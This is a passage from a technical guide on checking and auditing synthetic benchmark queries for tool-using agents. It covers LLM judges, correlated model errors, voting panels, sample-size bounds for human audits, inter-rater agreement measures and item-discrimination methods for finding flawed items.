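An F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can be just as hard to interpret. In *SynAE*, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judge whether the tool calls in 100 synthetic items fulfilled the task, and they report an F1 score of 0.86 and a kappa of 0.61. If 75% of the items were valid and the F1 score is for recognizing valid ones, a checker that accepted everything would also score about 0.86. Its kappa would be zero, so Mistral did better than that, but we can't tell from these two scores how many of the invalid items Mistral caught.

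Checkers also get good results when they are tested on planted errors. *SynthTools* (2025) reports that its judge of simulated tool responses was right in 680 of 698 cases (97%). Many of these cases were deliberately mismatched pairs of calls and responses. *AgentSynth* (2025) used a harder version of this test for a model that judges whether an agent has completed a computer task. It took successful attempts and changed them slightly, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name. The judge accepted only 12% of these near misses but still accepted 94% of attempts with harmless changes.

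Planted errors are useful because the right answer is known and a team can make as many as it needs, but they test only whether a checker catches mistakes that somebody thought of. Kamoi and colleagues avoided them for this reason and collected 900 responses in which any errors had occurred naturally. In one of their tasks, which resembles query generation, a model has to write a maths problem that meets several requirements, along with a solution. GPT-4 made at least one error in 62% of its responses to this task. The best models of early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had very low recall when detecting errors across the whole collection and did much worse than people.

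Those models are far behind current ones. But *Firefly* (Lu et al., 2026) also tested a judge on naturally occurring errors and estimated its recall at only about 69%. A team that reports recall on planted errors should probably treat it as an upper limit on recall for naturally occurring ones.

### When the checker shares the generator's mistakes

A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose an expense tool requires the number of a single expense, but its documentation calls this only an "ID". If the generator and the checker both interpret "ID" as the report number, the checker will accept the defective query.

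The risk is greatest when the same model writes and checks the queries, as in the SAP pipeline, where o3-mini judges sequences built from its own guesses.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested how consistently models judge their own work. They had ten models generate something with a particular property and then asked each model whether its output had that property. After listing examples of a concept, the models confirmed only about 80% of the time that all of the examples were valid.

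In a medical test of ten models, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. This correlation comes from one field and doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it means a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that its output is right. Consistency alone is therefore a weak reason to choose a model for a pipeline that checks its own output.

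Using a model from another company helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

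Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did models of similar size. Pairs of more accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A team that replaces its checker with a stronger model should therefore catch more defects, but the defects it misses are more likely to be mistakes that a strong generator also makes.

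Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the marking key for the others. This judge tended to overestimate models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Similarly, if a generator writes the reference sequence for a new benchmark and a related model checks it, the checker can accept a wrong sequence because it makes the same mistake as the generator.

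### Voting panels

Some teams have several models vote on whether a query is defective. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, did this to remove unsolvable queries from ToolBench's 1,100 test queries. They had good reason not to trust a single weak model. In the original ToolBench scoring, GPT-3.5 decides whether each query is solvable. Over six runs of two kinds of agent on the same 200 queries, the number it called solvable ranged from 116 to 168, although a query's solvability shouldn't depend on which agent attempts it.

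Guo and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a vote among GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 on whether each query was solvable, which kept 765 queries. They say a query was kept if "more than two models" judged it solvable. That would mean all three, but they may have meant at least two. On 100 questions with human labels, GPT-4 Turbo was right 80% of the time, Gemini Pro 82%, Claude 2 71% and GPT-3.5 65%. They don't give the accuracy of the vote. If the three models' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time, only five points better than Gemini Pro.

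People who reviewed the same test set came to different totals. *AnyTool* (2024) kept 632 queries (57%) after a manual review. Iskander and colleagues judged 67% of their sample solvable, closer to the 70% that the vote kept. Some of this variation must come from different standards, so it isn't clear how many of the vote's decisions were wrong. The vote also checked only whether queries were solvable. *CodeTool* (2025) later filtered the accepted queries again, partly because some of the benchmark's tool calls used parameters that didn't match the documentation.

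The more basic problem is that the models' errors are not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same items. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effective votes is

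$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more similar judges can't raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Five judges already reach about 90% of the value for nine.

The nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. All nine models agreed on 319 items, but their verdict was wrong on 29 of them (9%).

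Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. Checks on test queries may have clearer answers, but some, such as whether two requests belong together, are probably just as ambiguous.

Recent models show a similar pattern on factual questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a vote could not pick out the model that was right.

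A different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with models built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The causes are unclear. Both kinds of judge might read instructions too literally or share assumptions from their training, or the human labels might follow unwritten conventions.

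None of this means that a second checker is useless. It may help more as a veto than as a vote, so that a query survives only if both checkers accept it. Suppose each checker misses 20% of defective queries and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If $q$ is the share of defective queries that each checker misses and $\phi$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$q^2 + \phi\,q(1-q)$$

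The same formula gives the share of sound queries that both wrongly reject. If 30% of the generated queries are defective, the results are:

| | Recall | Sound queries rejected | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80% | 10% | 8.7% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 96% | 19% | 2.1% |
| Two checkers, errors correlated at 0.39 | 90% | 15% | 4.9% |

With the correlation that Kohli found between the checkers' errors, the second checker still removes about half of the remaining defects, compared with about three quarters if the errors were independent.

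*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing methods that spot false claims in language models' answers, used a similar rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled every claim in 6,448 answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims. This left 4,873 answers, or 76%.

Two human annotators also agreed more on the answers that passed the filter, with a kappa of 0.797 on a sample taken before filtering and 0.922 on a sample taken after. Many of the claims the models disagreed on therefore seem to have been ambiguous for people too, so the disagreements are useful even if neither model is especially accurate.

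The filter was worse at removing errors that the models shared. After filtering, the models' labels agreed with those of the two annotators at kappas of 0.821 and 0.848, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.922. This gap suggests that some shared errors survived, although Dentan and colleagues treat the automatic labels as agreeing with people nearly as well as people agree with each other.

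Both models came from OpenAI, but training may not be the only cause. The models saw only three short extracts from one Wikipedia page, while the annotators could consult any page. Many of the remaining disagreements occurred when the original page didn't contain the answer. Two checkers that read the same incomplete tool documentation would have the same problem, even if they came from different companies. Running the tool call would provide evidence that neither checker has.

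Requiring complete agreement also left the benchmark with shorter answers. Based on the published totals, the answers that were kept averaged 4.3 claims and the discarded ones about 8.5, since a longer answer gives the models more chances to disagree. A pipeline that required two checkers to agree on every step of a query would probably lose many of its longest queries for the same reason.

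## Auditing the accepted queries by hand and reporting the result

A residual defect rate calculated from a checker's recall is only as reliable as the small labelled sample used to estimate that recall. An audit measures the rate directly by having people read a random sample of the accepted queries and count the defective ones. What the raters see and how the team treats their disagreements can change the result tenfold.

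### The procedure

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that is a good example to follow for most of the steps. The benchmark's 959 multiple-choice questions test whether misleading information, such as a true statement about the wrong year, leads language models to a wrong answer.

The team first freezes the set by giving it a version number and making no more edits. If people keep repairing queries during the audit, the result describes a set that no longer exists. Wang and colleagues found one faulty item and left it in because they had run all their model tests on the frozen version. A team that wants to repair the faults it finds should release a new version and shouldn't quote the old defect rate for it.

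Next, the team draws a random sample from each class before anyone starts reading. Wang and colleagues picked items with a fixed random seed, so others can check that nobody swapped an awkward item for an easier one. When picking items, they also ignored how models had answered the questions.

The raters shouldn't see the generator's labels or the checker's verdicts, because these could sway their judgement. The same risk makes it worthwhile to relabel classes blind. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a paper on an AI platform for analysing brain scans, compared 272 automatic verdicts with the evidence by hand, apparently with each verdict in view, and confirmed 96% of them. When Wang audited 420 items from *MIRROR* with the automatic scores hidden, the human and automatic labels differed on 10%. The two benchmarks are too different for this gap to measure the effect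 of hiding the verdicts.

At some point, though, the raters have to see the reference sequence to check it. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026), which generated exam questions in Korean, dealt with a similar problem by splitting the task in two. Annotators first judged the wording of a question, and saw the list of facts it was supposed to rest on only after recording their answers. For the SAP queries, a rater could first read the query and the tool documentation and write down a class and a sequence of tools, then see the reference sequence and decide whether it is also right.

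Two people should independently answer yes-or-no questions about each query rather than score it on a scale. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had two people rate generated exam questions from 1 to 5 for ambiguity, correctness of the answer, solvability and format. Agreement was about what chance would produce for correctness and worse than chance for the other three. They therefore based their defect rate on a separate yes-or-no question about fatal flaws. Even if raters used a scale consistently, the team would still have to decide which score makes a query defective.

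For queries to tool-using agents, three questions would cover most defects other than a wrong class:

- Can an agent get everything it needs from the text and the available tools?
- Does the reference sequence do everything the user asked for, and nothing else?
- Would any other reasonable answer also get full marks?

A "no" to any of them makes the query defective. Raters should add a note to each "no" and be able to answer "unsure".

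A third person then settles the disagreements, and the team keeps the original answers so that it can report how often the raters agreed. All three should be humans rather than language models, and none should have helped build the set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used two language models from different families to audit automatic scores, and acknowledges that the models' agreement doesn't measure error.

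### How many queries to read

Suppose a share $p$ of the accepted queries is defective. The chance that a random sample of $n$ queries contains no defects is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the one-sided 95% upper bound for a clean sample:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an audit of 60 accepted queries finds no bad ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad queries is 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample of 60 would occur less than one time in 20. For 150 clean queries the bound is 2.0%. The bound is approximately $3/n$ for $n$ clean queries, so halving it requires reading about twice as many. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean queries.

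When the raters do find defects, the bound is the rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing that few:

| Defects found | Bound with 60 queries | Bound with 150 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 5.1% |

A team that wants to show a defect rate below 5% shouldn't plan on exactly 60 queries. Even if only 2% of the set is defective, a sample of 60 has a 70% chance of containing at least one defect, which raises the bound to 7.7% or more.

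The formula also assumes that the raters notice every defect. If they notice only 80%, the bound must be divided by 0.8, so 150 apparently clean queries give a bound of about 2.5% instead of 2.0%. Few teams know their raters' recall, but they could estimate it by adding some queries with known defects to the sample.

### Queries that come from the same template

The arithmetic treats each query as a separate test of the generator, which is wrong if several queries share a source of error. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn competition maths problems into small programs. Each program can produce new versions of a problem with different numbers and names, and calculate the answers. Six auditors with PhDs in technical fields solved a sample of new versions without seeing the code, then compared their answers with the programs' answers.

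The auditors accepted all 209 new versions, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. However, the versions came from only 149 programs, 60 of which supplied two each. A mistake in a program would probably affect both of its versions, so the second version is weaker evidence than the first. Counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0%. Cheng and colleagues report both figures, but 2.0% is the better choice unless there is evidence that errors within a program are independent.

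The difference was small here because no program supplied more than two versions. For an audit of 150 queries, ten from each of 15 templates, the bound would be 2.0% if errors were independent but 18% if each template counted as one observation.

The SAP pipeline has a milder form of this problem because it writes queries for five classes from each path through the tools. If o3-mini wrongly predicted that one tool's output could feed the next, all five queries may have an unworkable reference sequence. The easiest solution is to draw at most one query per path. If sampling each class separately makes that impossible, the team can calculate the bound from the number of paths instead of queries.

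### What a separate bound for each class costs

An overall bound of 5% says little about any one class. If a fifth of the queries belong to a class and a fifth of those are defective, they add only four percentage points to the overall rate. A benchmark that reports scores by class therefore needs an audit of each class, and the cost multiplies. For the SAP team's five generated classes, the formula gives these numbers:

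| Bound for each class | Clean queries needed per class | Total for five classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 295 |
| 2% | 149 | 745 |

With two raters and five minutes per reading, a 5% bound for each class would take about 49 hours, compared with 10 hours for a single overall bound. The audit in the last row is impossible because the set has only 428 generated queries.

Raters can read fewer queries in small classes than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the sample comes from a very large set, but in a small class, each query they read leaves noticeably fewer that could be defective. If a class has 80 queries, 42 clean ones are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most three of the 80 are defective. This applies only to the existing queries, and a bound for new queries from the same generator still requires 59 clean ones.

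Splitting a small audit evenly among the classes leaves too few queries in each class for a tight bound. If auditors check 12 queries from each of five classes and find no flaws, the upper bound on the flaw rate in each class is still 22%. Zheng and colleagues sampled 25 questions from each of six generators. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in two of the questions from Llama 4 Maverick, and no rater found one in those from GPT-5-mini. The upper bound for GPT-5-mini is still 11%, so the sample is too small to show that it writes better questions.

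It's more sensible to read extra queries from the classes most likely to have problems, such as those with many disagreements in the confusion table. The overall defect rate then has to weight each class by its size. In *MISLEADQA*, annotators read 50 of the 192 questions about things that share a name, but only 30 of the 400 questions about minimum wages, which came from a database. The only defect they found was among the 50, so the unweighted rate is 1 in 150, or 0.7%. The weighted estimate is 1/50 × 192/959, or 0.4%.

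### What agreement between raters shows

Most audits report how often the raters agreed, but the usual measures can point in opposite directions. In *BenchBench*, both raters answered the question about fatal flaws for 146 items, and they agreed on 97.3% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in much the same way as Cohen's kappa, was only 0.32. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if somebody shuffled all the labels at random, $D_e$:

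$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The published figures fit one item that both raters flagged and four that only one of them flagged. The raters would then have disagreed on 4 of 146 items, or 2.7%. Because only 6 of the 292 labels were "flawed", randomly shuffled labels would disagree on 4.0% of items. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore 1 − 2.7/4.0, or about 0.32.

Alpha is low here because nearly all the labels are the same, which is also why kappa was low for the infeasible tasks in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* when they audited three benchmarks of spoken questions in Korean. Two raters decided whether each item gave enough evidence for one clear answer. They agreed on 92.1% of items, but kappa was only 0.147, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.913. Kim and colleagues attribute the low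 kappa to the imbalance in the labels, not to unreliable raters.

That is only partly right. Their percentages imply that both raters rejected 3 of the 353 items with complete labels, and that only one rater rejected each of another 28. The raters agreed that most items were fine but hardly agreed on which ones weren't. A high AC1 doesn't show this disagreement, which readers of a defect audit need to know about.

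Wang's *MIRROR* shows the opposite pattern. Five people labelled 600 items and all five agreed on only 85.5% of them, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.851. Kappa was presumably high because the labels were spread more evenly.

A team can publish four counts instead of choosing one coefficient: the queries that both raters rejected, those that only the first rejected, those that only the second rejected, and those that both accepted. Readers can calculate any of these measures from the counts. They can also see how much the defect rate depends on how disagreements are treated. For the Korean benchmarks, the rate is 8.8% if one rejection is enough to count a query as defective and 0.8% if both raters must reject it. Kim and colleagues used the stricter one-rejection rule and present their results as lower bounds on quality, which is reasonable when no third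 person settles the disagreements.

Settling disagreements can change the reported figure just as much. Of the 42 items in *MIRROR* on which the human and automatic labels differed, Wang counted only one as a real labelling error. The others were ambiguous or borderline items, or cases where a program had misread a model's response. That may be fair for an audit of labels, but ambiguity in a test query is itself a defect. It would also be better for someone other than the benchmark's author to make these decisions.

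### Why published results are hard to compare

The share of items that people accept ranges from 28% to over 99% in recent benchmarks, but the figures measure different things:

| Benchmark | What people examined | Accepted | Reasons to reject an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MISLEADQA* | 150 finished items | 149 (99.3%) | The text doesn't follow the intended design |
| Korean speech benchmarks | 353 finished items | 322 (91.2%) | Either rater finds no clear answer |
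| *KLEAR* | 301 candidates that had passed automatic checks | 252 (83.7%) | Any of five criteria, including unnatural wording |
| SkillGenBench | 678 candidates that had passed automatic checks | 187 (27.6%) | Any of five criteria, including the wrong difficulty |

The *MISLEADQA* figure is high partly because people had already done much of the filtering. Two language models screened 1,100 candidates and flagged 266, and a person then reviewed every flagged item. The release left out 116 candidates. The final audit was also fairly narrow, since the annotators assumed that the source facts were correct and didn't fully check the wrong answer options. The result therefore shows that the questions follow their design, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are true.

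Raters in the Korean speech audit answered a broader question, and every disagreement counted as a defect. They accepted 27 of 30 items that a language model had generated and people had reviewed, and 26 of 29 that people had written themselves. Either the people made about as many mistakes as the model, or raters would reject about a tenth of almost any set of items under this way of counting. A team can find out which by including human-written queries in its own audit. The SAP team could do this easily because its set already includes 75 real queries.

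*KLEAR* comes closest to measuring how many defects automatic checks miss. GPT-5.5 had judged all 301 candidates acceptable on eleven criteria, but people still found a defect in 49 of them (16.3%). GPT-5.5 had also written the questions, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The most common problem was awkward Korean, which affected 7% of candidates. The listed facts failed to support the recorded answer in only 2%. For a benchmark where awkward wording doesn't matter, the comparable defect rate would be lower than 16%.

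Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, built SkillGenBench to test systems that turn software code and documents into reusable instructions for agents. The 27.6% is the share of tasks that passed human review, not a defect rate. Reviewers rejected tasks that were too easy as well as tasks that were unclear or had poor test cases. Finding out how many of the 187 accepted tasks are still defective would take a new sample and preferably new raters.

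The defect rate for one kind of generated item is a poor guide to the rate for another, even with the same generator and the same auditors. The auditors in *VeRA* accepted every simple new version of an existing problem, but only 1,733 of 2,299 problems (75%) that GPT-5 had made harder. After repairs and another audit, the accepted total rose to 2,187. For the simple versions, the pipeline could test each program on the original problem, whose answer was known, but it had no such test for the harder ones.

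### The minimum a report should state

A reader needs only a few numbers to judge how well a team checked its queries. Kim and colleagues publish nearly all of them for *KLEAR*:

| What to report | Figures for *KLEAR* |
|---|---|
| Items generated | 1,964 |
| Items rejected by each check | 1,337 failed at least one of the eleven criteria, and 1,204 were too easy (many failed both checks) |
| Items repaired | 1,662 after the automatic checks, of which 329 then passed, and 49 after human review, of which 35 then passed |
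| Items read by people | 301 of the 623 that passed the automatic checks |
| Defective items found | 49 |
| Model that generated the items | GPT-5.5 |
| Models that checked them | GPT-5.5 for the eleven criteria, GPT-5-nano for difficulty |

The separate counts for each check matter because the total yield mixes defects with other reasons for rejection. Only 32% of *KLEAR* candidates passed the automatic checks, but 333 of the original candidates met all eleven criteria and failed only because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, answered them correctly. The low yield therefore does not show that GPT-5.5 writes mostly defective questions.

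The counts for repaired queries also matter, because a repair can introduce a new fault. People rejected 14 of the 49 *KLEAR* questions again after GPT-5.5 had revised them, and eight of those failed a criterion they had met before the revision.

The report should also say how the team drew the audit sample and what the raters could see, and give the four counts of the raters' answers and the upper bound. If the benchmark has classes, it should give these numbers for each class. *KLEAR* reports the results of its automatic checks by class, with pass rates from 25% to 34% depending on how GPT-5.5 had to change the original question.

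## Using model answers to find the defects that remain

An audit estimates how many accepted queries are defective, but it finds only the defective ones in its sample. To look for the others, a team can run several models on the whole benchmark and study which queries each one passes. This can expose defects that a careful reader would miss, including some that aren't in the query's text. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths question whose answer is 7 dollars. The question and the recorded answer are fine, but the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

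### Three patterns worth checking

The simplest pattern is a query that every model fails. It may be impossible or have a wrong reference, but it may also just be hard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a similar pattern, repeated failure by one strong model. The company's o3 model did not consistently solve 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and 59.4% had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

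By contrast, all 15 tasks that no agent solved in the study by Keren and colleagues were sound, probably because their pipeline had already removed most impossible tasks. A task that every agent fails is therefore less likely to be defective if the earlier checks were thorough.

A pass doesn't prove that a task is sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the task description didn't mention a required parameter, but the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

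A query is also suspicious if strong models fail it and weak ones pass. The weather request for "a specific location" could produce this result because it rewards agents that guess the location instead of asking for it.

Finally, most models may agree on an answer other than the reference. For example, if most models chose Fahrenheit for the *APIGen* request about the weather in Palo Alto, someone should check whether the query gives any reason for the reference call to use Celsius.

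### Calculating item discrimination

Item discrimination measures how well a query separates strong models from weak ones. A common version is the correlation between passing a query and the score on all the other queries:

$$r_j = \operatorname{corr}(x_j,\; S - x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the model passes query $j$ and 0 if it fails, and $S$ is the number of queries the model passes. Subtracting $x_j$ prevents the query from being correlated with itself.

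In this invented example, five models attempt four queries:

| Model | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.91 |

The three models that failed query 4 passed 3, 3 and 2 of the other queries, while the two that answered it correctly passed only 1 and 0. Passing query 4 is therefore strongly negatively correlated with passing the others, so someone should read query 4 to check it for a defect.

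Query 4 also distorts the discrimination values of the other queries. Without it, the value for query 2 rises from 0.17 to 0.76, so it makes sense to recalculate the values after removing a confirmed defect. If all five models failed a query, its discrimination would be undefined because the scores on it would not vary, so a team has to list such queries separately.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares this measure with many others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it ranked a random bad question above a random good one 87% of the time, compared with 88% for the best measure. On a set of high-school maths questions, it did so 79% of the time, compared with 91% for the best measure. None of these measures shows what is wrong with a question.

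There is less evidence for generated items. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between negative discrimination and the fatal flaws that people had identified, with an interval from −0.60 to 1.00.

### How "Fantastic Bugs" flags and reviews questions

Truong and colleagues start from the fact that most benchmarks report a single average score. This makes sense if one underlying ability explains the results. They show that, under this assumption, the chance that model $i$ passes question $j$ depends only on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty $z_j$:

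$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

A more able model then has a better chance on every question, so no two questions should be negatively correlated. The researchers use three signals to find questions that break this pattern:

- Average tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly success on one question goes with success on each of the others, assuming that a continuous skill lies behind each pass or fail.
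- Item scalability compares a question's overall association with the other questions to what chance would produce.
- Item-total correlation is nearly the same as the discrimination measure above, except that the total includes the question itself.

The assumption of a single ability may not hold for a benchmark with several classes of query. A model could be good at conditional requests and bad at implicit ones, which would make some sound queries look suspicious. In these cases, Hardy and colleagues recommend applying such measures within each topic.

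Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. The three signals found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures, but none of them found all 88. The team then used tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed flaws in 84% of the questions picked from the benchmark where the method did best.

To save the experts time, the team also tried using OpenAI's o1 as a judge. The judge receives a question, its answer key, and several models' responses with their grades. It either labels the question valid or attributes the problem to ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a grading fault. An expert then checks the judge's reasoning.

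Truong and colleagues tested the judge on the first 100 GSM8K questions, a sample chosen without the statistical signals. People found about 30 of these invalid. Roughly 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. They report that the judge identified invalid questions with 98% precision.

The reported precision of 98% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. If only 30 questions were invalid, a single false alarm would lower precision to at most 30 of 31, or 97%. The 98% might be an average over several runs, or the share of all 100 questions that the judge classified correctly. The paper also doesn't report recall.

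The task was also fairly easy, because the judge's instructions describe this grading fault in detail and include an example in which the grader rejected "10.00" for not matching the answer key's 10. The sample had only about two other defects, so the trial shows little about whether the judge can find ambiguous wording or wrong answers.

### An audit with many more false alarms

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used the third pattern, agreement on another answer, to look for wrong labels in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran ten models on 48,662 questions and flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer other than the reference. This produced 1,140 flags, 795 of them from one benchmark, AthenaBench.

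GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions by searching authoritative sources, such as public databases of software vulnerabilities:

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The reference is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The reference and the models' answer are both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Some of the confirmed errors are clear. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The reference answer is 60, but most models correctly answered 52. Others are closer to disputes, such as a question where the reference answer matches one official assessment of a vulnerability's severity and the models' answer matches another.

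Two people reviewed a sample of 50 verdicts and upheld 46. Two of the other four were mistakes by GPT-5.4, and the cited evidence couldn't settle the remaining two.

### Why 98% and 23.8% are not rival results

The two percentages describe different steps. The 98% is for a model that reviews questions, and the 23.8% is for a rule that chooses which questions to review. Both studies have a figure for each step:

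| | Truong and colleagues | Berriche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that counted | Ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, grading faults | Wrong reference answers |
| Flags confirmed | Up to 84% of the top 50 | 23.8% of 998 |
| Test of the model reviewer | 98% precision on the first 100 GSM8K questions | People upheld 46 of 50 verdicts (92%) |

The model reviewers look similar, but they had to find very different faults. A grading fault is visible in the responses, whereas checking a cybersecurity label may require outside evidence.

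The gap between the flagging methods is larger, but even those figures aren't directly comparable. Truong and colleagues counted more kinds of fault, and their experts read only the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. Berriche and colleagues checked most of the questions that passed a fixed threshold, including many that looked less suspicious.

The choice of models probably also matters. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared several signals on the same 19,164 items, using answers from 114 models. Leaving ambiguous items aside, 73.5% of the 200 items with the most disagreement across all models were mislabelled. When disagreement was measured among only the ten strongest models, the figure rose to 91.5%.

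Their own indicator reached 95%. It fits two curves to each item, one in which the strongest models almost always match the reference and one in which they almost never do. An item is suspicious if the second curve fits better. The indicator needs many models, though, as its precision among the 100 most suspicious items shows:

| Number of models | New indicator | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
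|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

(With seven models, the last column uses all seven.)

These percentages may be too high, because GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong after weighing arguments from other strong models. If strong models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may well count a correct label as wrong.

The indicator flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, although Land and Bikel treat all GPQA labels as correct. Weak models answered these questions almost at random, while strong models chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong label can produce the same pattern, so the models' answers alone can't show whether the label is wrong.

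### When a benchmark learns to agree with its models

Acting on flags without checking them can unfairly raise the score of the model whose answers produced them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound queries, and models A and B each pass 80 of them, with unrelated failures. If a team drops the 20 queries that A fails, A's score rises to 100%, while B's stays at about 80%. Models related to A would probably gain too, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

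Changing the references can be worse than dropping queries. If Berriche and colleagues had replaced every checked reference with the models' preferred answer, they would have corrected 238 references and made 653 correct ones wrong. Dropping all the flagged questions would have removed the 653 with correct references, which are useful for measuring progress because most models got them wrong.

Model answers reveal only some errors. If the generator put the wrong tool in a reference sequence and the tested models make the same mistake, they will all pass and the query will look easy. A team that investigates only failures will therefore remove more of the defects that lower its models' scores than of those that raise them.

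Agreement with bad labels can be suspicious. Land and Bikel found a reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) that agreed with 78% of the labels their indicator had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### Safeguards

A flag should prompt a reviewer to look at the query. The reviewer should reject it only if they can give a reason that doesn't depend on any model's score, such as "no tool can supply the currency".

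The models that raise flags should also be separate from the models in the final ranking, and preferably come from different companies. GPT-5.4's roles in the cybersecurity audit included helping to raise the flags, checking them, grading models' answers and being ranked itself. Its part in the flagging did not harm the rankings because Berriche and colleagues left the reference answers unchanged, but it would have mattered if they had released a corrected benchmark.

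It is difficult to keep the models used to find defects completely separate from the models being ranked. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, and found that precision improved when they included larger and newer models, which are usually the ones a team wants to rank. A reasonable compromise is to recalculate the flags without each company's models in turn and look closely at any query that gains or loses a flag. When Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from their set, the order of suspicious items hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that the other models share with it.

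People should make the final decision without knowing which models failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure close to this. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, based on models' attempts at them. Five engineers then judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis. They found 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher.

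The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they may have expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged queries would reduce this bias and show how many defects the flags miss. Reviewers need to see the models' answers to find grading faults, but a team can hide the models' names and have reviewers grade the answers before they see the program's grades.

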